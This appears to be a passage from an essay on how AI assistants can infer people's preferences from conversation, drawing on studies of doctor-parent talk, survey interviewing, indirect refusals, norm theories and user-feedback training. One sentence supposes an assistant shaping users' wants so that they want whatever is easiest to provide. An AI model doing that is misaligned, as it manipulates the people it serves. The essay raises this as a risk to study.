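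Antibiotics don't work against viruses, but doctors who thought an illness was viral still prescribed them 62% of the time when they believed the parent wanted them, compared with 7% when they didn't. The parents' actual expectations made no detectable difference. Some doctors may have justified an unnecessary prescription to themselves by deciding afterwards that the parent had wanted it, so the gap may overstate the effect of their beliefs.

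Stivers and colleagues (2003), in *Why do physicians think parents expect antibiotics*, analysed audio recordings of 295 of the visits to find out where these beliefs came from. Parents rarely asked for antibiotics outright. But in 45% of visits they suggested or implied a diagnosis when describing the problem ("I thought maybe it was strep"), while most other parents only listed symptoms. In 17% they questioned the doctor's diagnosis, for example by saying "He doesn't?" when told the child had no ear infection.

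The table shows how strongly two of these moves were associated with the doctors' beliefs and with the parents' own answers. An odds ratio of 5.23 means the odds were 5.23 times as high when the parent made that move, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| What the parent did | Odds ratio for the doctor believing they expected antibiotics | Odds ratio for the parent having said so beforehand |
|---|---|---|
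| Suggested a diagnosis | 5.23 | 1.48 |
| Questioned a viral diagnosis | 2.73 | 0.69 |

Neither figure in the last column differs significantly from 1. If half of the parents who only listed symptoms wanted antibiotics, an odds ratio of 1.48 would mean that about 60% of those who suggested a diagnosis also wanted them, and an odds ratio of 5.23 would mean that about 84% did.

A noisily rational speaker model would make the same mistake as the doctors if it interpreted "maybe it was strep" as a request for the usual treatment. Suppose, as in the flight exchange, that the treatment is worth +1 to parents who want it and −1 to those who don't. The doctors' odds ratio then corresponds to a β of about 0.8, and the parents' answers to about 0.2. A modeller could lower β to make the model less confident, but this would treat the parents' choice of words as mostly noise when it may be good evidence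 of something else. Stivers and colleagues suggest that some parents mention strep because they fear the illness is serious or want to show that they are competent parents with a good reason to come.

The model therefore needs a grounding that includes a request for reassurance among the remark's possible meanings. The satisfaction ratings fit this explanation. Parents who expected antibiotics and didn't get them were no less satisfied with the visit, but parents whose expectations about communication went unmet were less satisfied.

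The parents' answers are an imperfect measure of what they wanted. The questionnaire asked how necessary they thought antibiotics were, which is partly a belief about medicine, and some parents may not have wanted to admit what they were hoping for. The parents were also mostly well-off and highly educated. The doctors thought that 34% of parents expected antibiotics, when 49% had said so. They therefore missed at least 44 parents who did, so they weren't simply too quick to hear a demand.

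Expectations also vary between places. Mangione-Smith, Heritage and colleagues (2006) cite surveys in which 50% to 70% of parents expected antibiotics, but only 17% of the 359 Italian parents interviewed for *Why do paediatricians prescribe antibiotics* did. The Italian paediatricians wrongly thought parents wanted antibiotics in 24% of cases and missed a real expectation in 10.5%. Whether these are percentages of all the parents or only of those who could be misjudged in that way, most of the parents who the paediatricians thought wanted antibiotics didn't. A listener who started with the American figures would probably do even worse. In Italy, however, the parents' actual expectations did predict what the doctors prescribed.

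*Parents' expectations for the management of pediatric diarrhea in the clinical setting* reports interviews with 36 parents and 18 hospital physicians in Bangladesh. Most parents believed antibiotics were better than other medicines, but most didn't expect them for their child's diarrhoea. Some physicians assumed that every parent expected them. A system that learned only how these parents rank medicines in general could easily make the same assumption.

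Doctors' own interests can also influence what they prescribe. According to the European review *Why Do Physicians Prescribe Antibiotics*, Romanian GPs and Italian paediatricians say some of the pressure they feel comes from how easily patients can switch doctors. A doctor who fears losing a family as patients might prescribe antibiotics even while thinking the parent probably doesn't want them.

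A Seattle study by Mangione-Smith, Zhou and colleagues, *Communication Practices and Antibiotic Use for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections in Children*, suggests what doctors could offer instead. It covered 794 visits for viral infections. Some doctors both suggested a way to relieve the symptoms, such as honey at bedtime, and explained that antibiotics wouldn't help. They were 85% less likely to prescribe antibiotics than doctors who did neither, and parents were 16% more likely to give their visits the top rating. The first result is partly circular, since a doctor who has just said antibiotics won't help is unlikely to prescribe them. But parents who received antibiotics didn't rate their visits any higher, though only 42 received them.

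### One word in the question

A doctor can ask what a patient wants, but the wording of the question may influence the answer. Heritage and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, tested this with 20 family doctors and 224 patients in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania. The patients listed their concerns before the visit. After observing four ordinary visits per doctor, the researchers randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask once the patient had described the main problem. One was "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other replaced "anything" with "something".

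Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 53% said yes to the "anything" question and 90% said yes to the "something" question, according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary of the trial by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Compared with ordinary visits, the "something" question reduced the number of listed concerns left unaddressed by 78%. The "anything" question had no statistically significant effect, although textbooks on medical interviewing recommend it.

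The usual explanation is that "any" tends to go with negatives. People say "I don't have any pain" but "I have some pain", so a question with "anything" suggests that the doctor expects a "no". Conversation analysts call this a difference in the two questions' structural preference.

A noisily rational speaker model that did not account for the question's wording would treat "no" as the same evidence whether patients were asked about "anything" or "something". Suppose that 40% of patients have a second concern, roughly the proportion the agency reports, and that patients without one always say "no". Then 24% of those who say "no" to "anything" have a second concern, compared with 6% of those who say "no" to "something". A model that pooled equal numbers of patients asked each question would estimate 16% for everyone who said "no", and one that took "no" literally would estimate zero.

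To correct for this, the assistant needs to use P(u | r, q), the probability of a reply (u) given what the person wants (r) and the question they are answering (q), instead of P(u | r). It would have to estimate these probabilities from cases like this one, in which someone has recorded the patients' concerns separately.

Heritage and colleagues found no sign that "something" biased the answers in the other direction by leading patients to invent concerns to please the doctor. Patients did not raise more concerns that were missing from their lists, and the visits took no longer. One wording therefore seems better than the other here, unlike in the earlier example of travellers who go along with whatever the assistant proposes, where asking about the early flight was as misleading as asking about the late one.

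The effect may not hold everywhere. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, tried a similar comparison in England with 21 GPs and 320 patients, and the choice between "any" and "some" seemed to make no difference. There was little for either question to improve, since only nine patients reported leaving without raising something they had planned to discuss. Of these, four had been asked about "some" other concerns, two had been asked about "any", and three had a GP who consulted as usual. In about half of the consultations without a scripted question, patients brought up a further issue unprompted.

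Leydon and colleagues point to several differences between the two trials, including that British patients see their GP for free and that the British trial included long-standing problems. They designed their trial to test whether a larger one was feasible, so it can't rule out a modest effect. The British doctors also asked "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", which is less natural than the American wording.

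The patients in both trials had recently thought about their concerns to fill in a questionnaire. But a traveller who hears "Anything else?" after booking a flight may say "no" because nothing comes to mind, and remember an hour later that they need to take a bicycle. An assistant that recorded from this "no" that the traveller had no further requirements would be wrong, even if the traveller had felt free to answer.

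### Letting the interviewer explain

Questions can also fail because the two people understand a word differently. Many survey organisations tell interviewers to read each question exactly as written and never explain it, so that everyone responds to the same words. Schober and Conrad (1997) compared this with a more flexible approach in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*. Unlike the medical studies, theirs was a laboratory experiment, but it used professional interviewers and questions from government surveys.

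Twenty-two interviewers from the US Census Bureau conducted 43 telephone interviews of 12 questions each. Respondents answered from fictional floor plans, receipts and descriptions, so the researchers knew the right answers. One question was how many half bathrooms a house had. The official definition requires two fixtures, such as a toilet and a sink. On some floor plans the small room had both, which made the question easy, and on others it had only one. Half of the interviewers could only repeat the question or probe neutrally. The rest could say whatever they thought would help the respondent understand the question as the survey's designers intended.

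Conrad and Schober, in *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, give these results:

| | Interviewers kept to the script | Interviewers could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in easy cases | 97% | 98% |
| Correct answers in complicated cases | 28% | 87% |
| Median length of interview | 3.41 minutes | 11.47 minutes |

A noisily rational speaker model with the official definition as its grounding would do well in the easy cases. In the complicated ones, it would infer from the answer "one" that the house probably had a half bathroom, because someone who knew it had none would have said "none". Assuming a more rational speaker would only make the model more confident in this wrong answer. Asking more people wouldn't help if most people count a room that contains only a toilet.

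Better grounding could solve this in theory, but the modeller would have to know in advance how each person uses each word. Letting people repair misunderstandings requires much less knowledge. Interviewers who were free to explain did so in 90% of the complicated cases, 39% after the person asked for help and 51% without being asked. People often didn't ask for the explanation they needed, so an assistant that waited for a traveller to say "What do you mean?" would miss many misunderstandings. In the easy cases, people almost never asked for help and interviewers almost never volunteered it, even though the interviewers couldn't see the floor plans.

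Explaining took about eight extra minutes per interview, or 40 seconds per question. Some of this was because interviewers new to the definitions sometimes read long ones out in full. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how often complicated cases occur. The figures in the table imply that explanations raise overall accuracy from about 90% to 97% if complicated cases make up 10% of a survey, and from 62.5% to 92.5% if they make up half.

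Interviewers who are allowed to explain may mislead people. In the experiment, when interviewers gave information, it contained inaccuracies in 7% of cases, and in more than half of those the person still answered correctly. Answers may also depend more on who asks the questions. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) checked this in a national face-to-face survey, reported in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects*. Flexible interviewing improved the answers without substantially or frequently increasing their dependence on the interviewer.

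Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know the right answers. In *Clarifying Question Meaning*, Conrad and Schober (2000) used conversational interviewing with a national telephone sample. Their overview, *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, describes how they interviewed people twice and examined whether and why the answers changed. An assistant could make a similar check by explaining the options and then asking about the same preference again.

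Unlike "bathroom", "a bit early" has no official definition. The traveller in the flight exchange might mean that they would have to get up too early, or that they would land hours before their meeting. Only the traveller can settle this, so the assistant has to ask. It may also need to explain its own words, since someone could take "the 7 a.m. flight" to mean one that lands at seven. Clarifying questions should help if the traveller's meaning is unclear. They may help less if the traveller is hedging to be polite, because the traveller can answer a follow-up question just as politely. Schober and Conrad's experiment did not test this, since its participants had no reason to be tactful about the number of bathrooms on a floor plan.

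### Refusals without a "no"

*Just Say No* (Kitzinger and Frith, 1999) discusses the role of tact in how young women refuse unwanted sex. Programmes to prevent date rape often teach women to say a clear "no" without giving reasons. Kitzinger and Frith argue that this advice ignores how people normally refuse almost any request.

Recordings collected by other researchers illustrate how people usually refuse. When Mark invites Jane to dinner, Jane pauses for 0.4 seconds and says, "Well it'd be great but we promised Carol already." In another recording, one person offers to teach another some programming, and the other replies, "Well I don't know if I'd wanna get all that involved." The first person then tries to change the other's mind by saying, "It's really interesting", which shows that they heard a refusal. Even parents responding to more than 100 requests by four-year-olds in Aberdeen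 often refused without the word "no".

Kitzinger and Frith also held focus groups with 58 female school and university students. Some said that refusing sex was simple, but many found a plain "no" difficult and thought it would seem rude, arrogant or foolish. They suggested saying that they were flattered, that they weren't ready yet, or that they were tired, ill or having their period. These were excuses they thought young men would accept, not their real reasons. One participant, Jill, said that having your period "would stop the boy from blaming you".

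Jill would be following a norm for her own purpose. She knows which excuses people accept, and she would use one to avoid a particular bad outcome. This is compatible with reward maximisation if the reward includes how the other person will react.

A noisily rational speaker model with a narrower reward, in which people care only about whether the dinner takes place, would misread Jane's reply. It would predict that anyone who didn't want to go would say "no", since that is the surest way to avoid it. Jane's failure to say "no" would then count as evidence that she might come, and "it'd be great" would strengthen that evidence. The model could also make a lasting mistake by treating the excuse as true. It might infer that Jane would love to come on another Saturday, or that a woman who says she isn't ready yet will want sex later.

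The main correction is to improve the grounding so that the pause, the "well", the compliment and the excuse together map to a refusal. A chance to repair would also help, if the listener makes it easy to confirm the refusal. In one of Kitzinger and Frith's examples, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, waits through two seconds of silence and suggests, "Probably not".

Kitzinger and Frith give no error rate for this grounding, which would sometimes fail. They say it is most unusual for people to "just say no", but the phone calls Kendrick and Torreira studied included flat refusals as well as hedged acceptances. Kitzinger and Frith also cite a claim that people hear a 0.2-second pause as a sign of refusal, but acceptances in those calls commonly came after a longer pause.

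Kitzinger and Frith claim only that listeners reacted as if they had been refused, not that the speakers wanted to refuse. They knew of no research that used recordings of people actually accepting or refusing sex, so they generalised from invitations to dinner and similar exchanges.

Kitzinger and Frith (1999) conclude that men who claim to have misunderstood an indirect refusal are making excuses, since men refuse things indirectly themselves and understand such refusals elsewhere. The argument is plausible, but their data came only from women. O'Byrne and colleagues (2006) point out that the study therefore couldn't demonstrate that young men share this understanding, and they extended it with two focus groups of young men. Group discussions still can't establish how often men recognise a refusal when they would rather not hear one.

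The missing error rate matters less for deciding how to act. Having sex with someone who doesn't want it is so much worse than stopping unnecessarily that a hesitant reply is reason enough to stop, even if the other person probably meant yes. The same reasoning applies to booking a flight, though the stakes are far lower. If a wrong booking is nine times as bad for the traveller as a missed one, the assistant should book only when it is at least 90% sure that they want the flight, and a hedged reply like the traveller's leaves it much less sure than that.

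## Theory: whether conversational norms can be written as rewards

Many of the students in Kitzinger and Frith's focus groups thought that saying a plain "no" would have bad consequences. If breaking a conversational norm has such consequences, someone modelling conversation as reward maximisation can include them as a penalty in the speaker's reward. The reward that speakers maximise then depends partly on whether they follow the patterns that conversation analysts find.

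### The price of saying no

Say that refusing the 7 a.m. flight has a social cost, c. The traveller gets r from accepting and −c from refusing, so a noisily rational traveller accepts with probability

P(accept | r, c) = exp(βr) / (exp(βr) + exp(−βc)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r + c))).

This is the logistic function of β(r + c). The table again assumes that the flight is worth +1 or −1, β is 1 and the assistant starts with even odds. It also treats the hedged reply as an acceptance, which sets aside the problem of grounding.

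| Social cost of refusing | Chance of accepting a flight worth +1 | Chance of accepting a flight worth −1 | Belief that they want it, after an acceptance | Belief that they want it, after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| c = 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

If refusing carries a social penalty of 2, an acceptance is weak evidence that the traveller likes the flight, because even travellers who dislike it accept 73% of the time. A refusal is stronger evidence than it would be without the penalty, because few people would incur the penalty to turn down a flight they wanted. After three acceptances, an assistant that ignored the penalty would be 95% sure that the traveller likes early flights, when it should be only 69% sure.

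These figures apply only if the assistant knows c. If it doesn't, it can learn only the sum r + c from acceptances, even if it knows β. A traveller who likes the flight and feels free to refuse (r = 1, c = 0) accepts exactly as often as one who dislikes it and finds refusing awkward (r = −1, c = 2). This is a simple case of many wants fitting the same behaviour, and the assistant can't tell them apart by watching more acceptances.

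The sum is enough for some purposes, such as predicting how the traveller will answer the next time the same assistant asks the same question. But an assistant that books flights without asking needs to know r, because the traveller then never has to refuse.

### Separating wanting from obligation

The simplest way to separate r from c is to let the traveller choose where there is nobody to disappoint, such as on an airline's website. Since c is zero there, the two travellers who looked identical would book the flight 73% and 27% of the time.

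Changing the question can also separate the traveller's reward from the flight, r, from the penalty for giving an awkward answer, c. "Shall I book the 7 a.m. flight?" makes refusing awkward, while "I don't suppose you'd want the 7 a.m. flight?" makes accepting awkward. If the penalty is the same size in both cases, the log-odds of accepting, ln(p / (1 − p)), are β(r + c) for the first question and β(r − c) for the second. If travellers accept 73% of the time when asked the first question and 5% when asked the second, the log-odds are about 1 and −3. With β at 1, r is their average, −1, and c is half their difference, 2.

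The two costs may not be equal, though. In the American trial of doctors' questions, "anything else" seemed to suppress patients' concerns, but "something else" didn't seem to inflate them. Asking "Seven or half past nine?" is safer and should bring c close to zero, but the answer shows only which of the two flights the traveller prefers.

People's efforts to avoid a question are also informative. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, retells anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and expect a favour in return. Later researchers have disputed this portrayal, but the reasoning applies to our traveller. If r is −1 and c is 2, the traveller's reward is −1 for accepting, −2 for refusing and 0 for not being asked, so they have a reason to book their own flight before the assistant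 can suggest one.

Now suppose that the norm gives people a warm feeling worth 2 for agreeing, instead of a penalty of 2 for refusing. Acceptance rates would be the same, but this traveller would gain 1 by accepting and would welcome the question. We can therefore learn whether social pressure is a burden from whether people avoid the question, but not from how often they accept. Avoidance also means that an assistant learning only from its own conversations will miss the people who find them most uncomfortable.

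### Conventions and conditional preferences

A fixed penalty doesn't explain why a blunt refusal should be penalised at all. Lewis's theory of convention, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view in philosophy, explains how some regularities sustain themselves. Each person conforms because they expect the others to, and gains by it, as with the lanterns in the Boston belfry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who synchronise their strokes without agreeing to.

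Hedging could work the same way. If people generally treat a hedge as a refusal, a traveller who wants the flight does best to say yes plainly, and one who doesn't can hedge and be understood. Neither loses anything by following this code, so the model doesn't need c. The learner then has a grounding problem, because it has to know which code the traveller is using.

Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from social norms, which often require people to give something up. On this account, people prefer to follow a social norm if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that others expect them to, and they follow it because of this preference. Brushing your teeth isn't a social norm in this sense, because you would do it whatever anyone else did. But you might not ask for a salary that reflects your education if you expected your co-workers to go by seniority.

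This makes c depend on the traveller's expectations. A travel agent who says "Just tell me if it's no good, everybody does" changes what the traveller expects other customers to do and what the traveller thinks the agent expects. If Bicchieri is right, c should fall while r stays the same. A model that treats c as fixed doesn't predict this, so the two models make different predictions.

*Norms as Equilibria*, a survey of rational-choice theories of norms, finds that there are consistent ways to account for norm-guided behaviour. This is a modest result, since some reward function can be found to fit any behaviour. Bicchieri goes further by requiring her theory to make predictions that experimenters can test by changing what people expect. The theory is a "rational reconstruction", so it need not describe what goes on in people's heads.

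### Games over whole conversations

These accounts score one reply at a time. Asher, Paul and Venant (2016), in *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts*, evaluate the whole conversation instead. Two players take turns, and each turn adds a finite string of moves, such as questions, answers and corrections. A player's goal is a set of possible conversations, called Win, and the player succeeds if the actual conversation belongs to that set. A "Jury", which may be a real jury, an electorate, or one of the two players, judges whether it does.

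The model treats conversations as endless. Real conversations end, but people rarely know which turn will be the last. If they did, a player whose interests conflicted with the other's would have no reason to cooperate on the last turn, so the other player would have no reason to cooperate on the turn before, and so on back to the first question, which nobody would have a reason to ask.

In this model, norms are conditions for winning. A player has to be consistent, respond to what the other has said, answer every attack, and avoid giving the same reply three turns running. Asher and colleagues describe a press conference at which a reporter asked whether somebody else had bought Senator Coleman's suits. The senator's spokesman replied that the senator had reported every gift he had received, and kept repeating this whatever the reporters asked. The reply could pass for an indirect answer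 the first time, but by the tenth it looked as if he had something to hide. A reward that scored each reply without considering earlier ones would miss the repetition, for the reason Abel and colleagues gave about rules that depend on history.

Another of their examples resembles the flight exchange. One person asks, "Are you available on Thursday afternoon? I need help moving in." The other replies, "I have a very important meeting on Thursday." The meeting is in the morning, and the asker suspects that the other person is free in the afternoon. In a model with one message and one response, the asker would accept the answer without challenging it only if they thought it was likely enough to be honest. In a longer game, they may do so because a challenge could cause annoyance or provoke an outright lie. Replying "OK, too bad" therefore doesn't show that the asker believes the excuse.

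Looking ahead can also explain why the traveller hedges, which the earlier model of a single reply couldn't do. Take the traveller for whom the early flight is worth −1 and refusing carries a penalty of 2, and suppose a later flight is worth +1 (all figures are invented). If they hedge, the assistant offers the later flight half the time and otherwise books the early one. Saying yes gives them −1, saying no gives −2, and hedging gives an average of 0. For a traveller who values the early flight at 1 and the later one at 0, saying yes gives 1 and hedging gives an average of only 0.5. The unwilling traveller therefore hedges and the willing one says yes, although neither cares about following a norm of hedging.

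The pattern no longer holds if the later flight is also cheaper. If that flight is worth 2 to the willing traveller, hedging gives them 1.5, so they will hedge too. What the assistant can infer from a hedge therefore depends on what travellers expect it to do next.

This improves on rewarding each reply separately, but it is harder to apply. Asher and colleagues focus on games in which one player wins and the other loses, which suits a cross-examination better than a travel booking. *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (2025) defines conversation games more broadly, so that players may have private objectives and update their beliefs as they talk. A value learner would still have to estimate how each reply changes the rest of the conversation. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) warns that many of the abstract terms in Asher and colleagues' games are difficult to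 estimate from data.

### Norms that create the options

A conversation analyst could accept all these models and still object that they begin with how people weigh up replies, without first explaining what makes something a reply. Schegloff argued that silence is a failure to answer only when an answer is due. The linguist Stephen Levinson argued in 1979 that activities such as lessons and cross-examinations limit what participants may contribute.

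Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, make a similar point using Lewis's comparison of conversation to baseball. A scoreboard shows the state of play, which determines what the players can do next. In conversation, some moves are unavailable whatever the speaker is willing to give up. You can't pronounce a couple married without the authority, or bet with someone who doesn't accept the bet.

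The modeller can reply that every decision model needs a list of options, and that norms can supply it. A chess player, for example, chooses the legal move that maximises the chance of winning. The modeller could also keep illegal moves on the list and give them a reward of negative infinity. Each move would then have the same probability as before, so to this extent the dispute is only about vocabulary.

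The difference between a penalised move and an unavailable one matters when the stakes are high. If the 7 a.m. flight meant missing a sister's wedding (r = −10), the model with c at 2 predicts that the traveller would accept it only about 0.03% of the time, and would otherwise refuse and take the penalty. But they couldn't accept a flight that nobody had offered, however much they wanted one. A modeller who treats a norm as an absolute limit when breaking it only carries a penalty will make wrong predictions in the cases that matter most to people.

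This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Reward maximisation doesn't specify which options exist or what each would do, so the modeller has to learn that by studying talk. Listing the options in advance would also be hard. Sterken and Kirkpatrick imagine people deciding where to eat when one says, "My knee is hurting." The others will understand this as a request for somewhere close by, which wouldn't appear in a list of restaurants. Lewis also noticed that listeners often adjust the conversational score to make an out-of-place remark acceptable, so the rules can change during a conversation.

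### Appropriate behaviour without calculation

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, model human decisions without numerical rewards. In their theory, people act as if answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? They reach the answers by completing patterns, much as a language model predicts the next word. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana.

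In the flight exchange, the traveller might recognise that a helpful person is making an offer, see themselves as considerate, and say what considerate people say. They needn't compare the pleasure of sleeping late with the embarrassment of refusing.

In Bicchieri's theory, people can follow a norm automatically and still have a conditional preference for following it. The theory treats beliefs and desires as dispositions, which people may notice only when something goes wrong. For example, someone who tells the truth without thinking about it might discover, if everyone else lied, that they were willing to be honest only if others were.

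Leibo and colleagues agree that both approaches are general enough to fit all the facts. For example, a sufficiently powerful predictor that reads "the goal is to maximise r" will predict the move that maximises r. They prefer their theory because they think it is simpler, and they compare reward functions to epicycles, the extra circles that Ptolemy's astronomy needed to fit the planets' movements. Their own theory relies on a predictor that has absorbed a vast amount of knowledge about social life, but they fairly answer that reward theories need this knowledge too. Even so, Armstrong and Mindermann's results suggest that simplicity is a poor guide to what people want, so a value learner has little reason to choose either theory for its simplicity.

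Stated this generally, the disagreement is only about vocabulary, but more specific versions can make different predictions. If r and c are fixed numbers and r falls steadily as the departure time gets earlier, acceptances should fall gradually too. A traveller who follows a script might accept just as readily at seven, half past six and six, then refuse at four because the offer no longer looks ordinary. Researchers could test these predictions by varying the departure time.

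### Wants that form during the talk

Leibo and colleagues also argue that people often acquire their preferences from what they do and from those around them. Someone who remembers many happy hours listening to sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music may conclude that they are the kind of person who likes it. Reward theories usually derive behaviour from preferences instead. Defenders of these theories can add a slower process that shapes the rewards, but Leibo and colleagues see this as another complication.

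*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise argues that preferences aren't basic. People first evaluate the options by separate standards, then weigh those standards against each other to decide. Sometimes they can't weigh them. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not be indifferent between them.

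This matters in the flight exchange because the traveller may have no settled r before the assistant asks. Suppose the low fare is worth 2 to them and the lost sleep −3, but they consider only what the conversation brings to mind. They want the flight if the assistant mentions only the fare (r = 2), but not if it also mentions when they would have to get up (r = −1). Rewording a question can change r as well as c, so someone comparing acceptance rates for two questions could mistake a change in what the traveller wants for social pressure.

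Having the travellers choose in private afterwards would help distinguish the two. If those who heard different questions choose alike, the wording probably affected only c. If they still choose differently, the conversation probably helped form what they want. The dispute also affects what an assistant should do, since one that can shape people's wants could satisfy them by making them want whatever is easiest to provide.

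The flight exchange is one of the easier cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single numerical reward can be reasonable in narrow contexts such as travel planning, because people often know how to trade time against comfort. They doubt that a reward learned in one context will carry over to others. An assistant might learn how much this traveller would pay for an extra hour in bed, but it couldn't work out from that whether the traveller should take a job that starts at six.

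### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow the norms appropriate to their social role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences, and cite Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2023) in support. They describe a good assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows for certain what people want and leaves hard choices to the person concerned. They argue that some existing training already relies on norms. When raters compare a language model's responses, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, and that judgement may have little to do with what they would want for themselves.

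Developers often train models to be honest, helpful and harmless. Sterken and Kirkpatrick propose an additional target, conversational alignment, which means following people's norms for handling context, including how they repair misunderstandings. A model could have all three of the usual qualities in general and still lose track of what it and the user have already established.

Neither proposal removes the need to infer preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant must still learn what each user prefers, and treat this as separate from learning how to assist. For example, a travel assistant that follows every conversational norm could still book the wrong flight if it misjudges what the user prefers.

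Role norms can nevertheless change what an assistant does with its conclusions. An assistant that follows the rule "Confirm before you spend a client's money" asks before booking, however sure it is. Under the earlier threshold, it books without asking once it is at least 90% sure. The assistant that ignored social costs wrongly became 95% sure after three acceptances, so it would have booked under the threshold. A rule that doesn't depend on the assistant's confidence therefore gives some protection when the speaker model is wrong.

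Existing norms can also be unfair. Leibo and colleagues cite Babcock and colleagues (2017), who found that women are asked to do unrewarding tasks more often than men, and also volunteer for them and agree to do them more often. An assistant might assign early flights within a team according to who says yes. A colleague who dislikes them but finds refusing very hard (r = −2, c = 3) would accept as often as one who likes them and feels no pressure (r = 1, c = 0), so both would appear equally content. The assistant could tell them apart only if they could refuse without feeling any pressure to accept.

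## Evidence from conversations with AI assistants

People who struggle to refuse a colleague may refuse software easily. If so, conversations with AI assistants could be better evidence of what people want than conversations between people. Conversations with assistants are also plentiful, and researchers have begun to train language models on them, mostly by treating a user's next message as a judgement of the answer before it.

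### How a chat log becomes a training signal

Asking users to rate every answer interrupts them, so Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for approval and disapproval in the messages people send anyway. Their scheme has one kind of positive feedback, such as "Great job!", and four kinds of negative feedback:

- The user rephrases the request.
- The user points out that the answer is wrong.
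- The user points out an error and explains how to correct it.
- The user asks for something the answer left out.

The idea of treating users' reactions as a reward is older than today's assistants. Liu and colleagues mention a 2019 chatbot that learned from its partner's attitude, and 2023 dialogue agents whose designers took the length of a user's replies as a sign of satisfaction. Such signals act as a very crude reward function that gives one number for how well the conversation is going, but a large language model can also use the content of a complaint.

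Developers can train models on such messages in several ways. The simplest is to make praised answers more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely. Another is to have a model rewrite the answer to address the complaint, then train on the new version. The system in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) converts users' replies into rules about what to do. Its prompt allows an empty list of rules if the user is satisfied but suggests nothing, so the system may learn nothing from a plain "thanks", which the simplest method treats as a reward.

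Researchers also disagree about whether an ordinary further request shows dissatisfaction with the previous answer. Liu and colleagues take "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" to imply that the first answer fell short. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) give "Can you make it longer?" as an example of a follow-up, which they take as a sign that the user understood the answer and is building on it. A traveller who types "Is there a later one?" could be rejecting the 7 a.m. flight or checking the alternatives before booking it.

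### How common and how accurate the signals are

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations to find out how often users give feedback. Some conversations came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models, and the rest from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. The second user message contained feedback in 43 of 74 Chatbot Arena conversations and 30 of 34 from WildChat. Complaints were common in later messages too, but praise was rare.

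A program would have to find this feedback. The one tested, based on the model GPT-4o-mini, found only 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Labelling every message as feedback would have been more accurate. Newer models should do better, but even the human annotators didn't always agree on whether a message was positive, negative or neither. Their agreement was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

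Praise can mislead even when it is correctly labelled. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests in general, and some users praised a model for answering something it should have refused. That praise may be good evidence of what those users wanted, but a developer who trains one model for everybody has reasons not to provide what they wanted.

### A noisy signal or a poor yardstick?

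Liu and colleagues then tested whether feedback improves a model. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations at a time, using GPT-4o-mini to write the new answers. The table shows the results for WildChat conversations on two benchmarks, where higher scores are better. WildBench has longer and harder questions than MT-Bench.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
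|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Promote praised answers, suppress criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten to address the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the content of complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it did much worse than ignoring feedback and answering random requests. One explanation the researchers suggest is that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid follows the actual request less closely.

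Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model write four flawed versions of each, one for each kind of error (swapping cause and effect, for example), which gave them 2,000 flawed answers. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve each answer, once with feedback explaining the error and once without. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They also had another language model judge which of the two improved versions was better. The last column covers only cases where the version written with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

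| Source of the problem | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Larger | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted error | Smaller | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real complaint | Larger | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaint | Smaller | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge saw the request and the two answers, but not the complaint. That may have mattered in the earlier study too. Using Chatbot Arena data, Liu and colleagues compared fresh answers with answers rewritten to address a complaint. Their scoring model rated the rewritten answer higher 48% of the time when its input included the complaint and 19% when it didn't.

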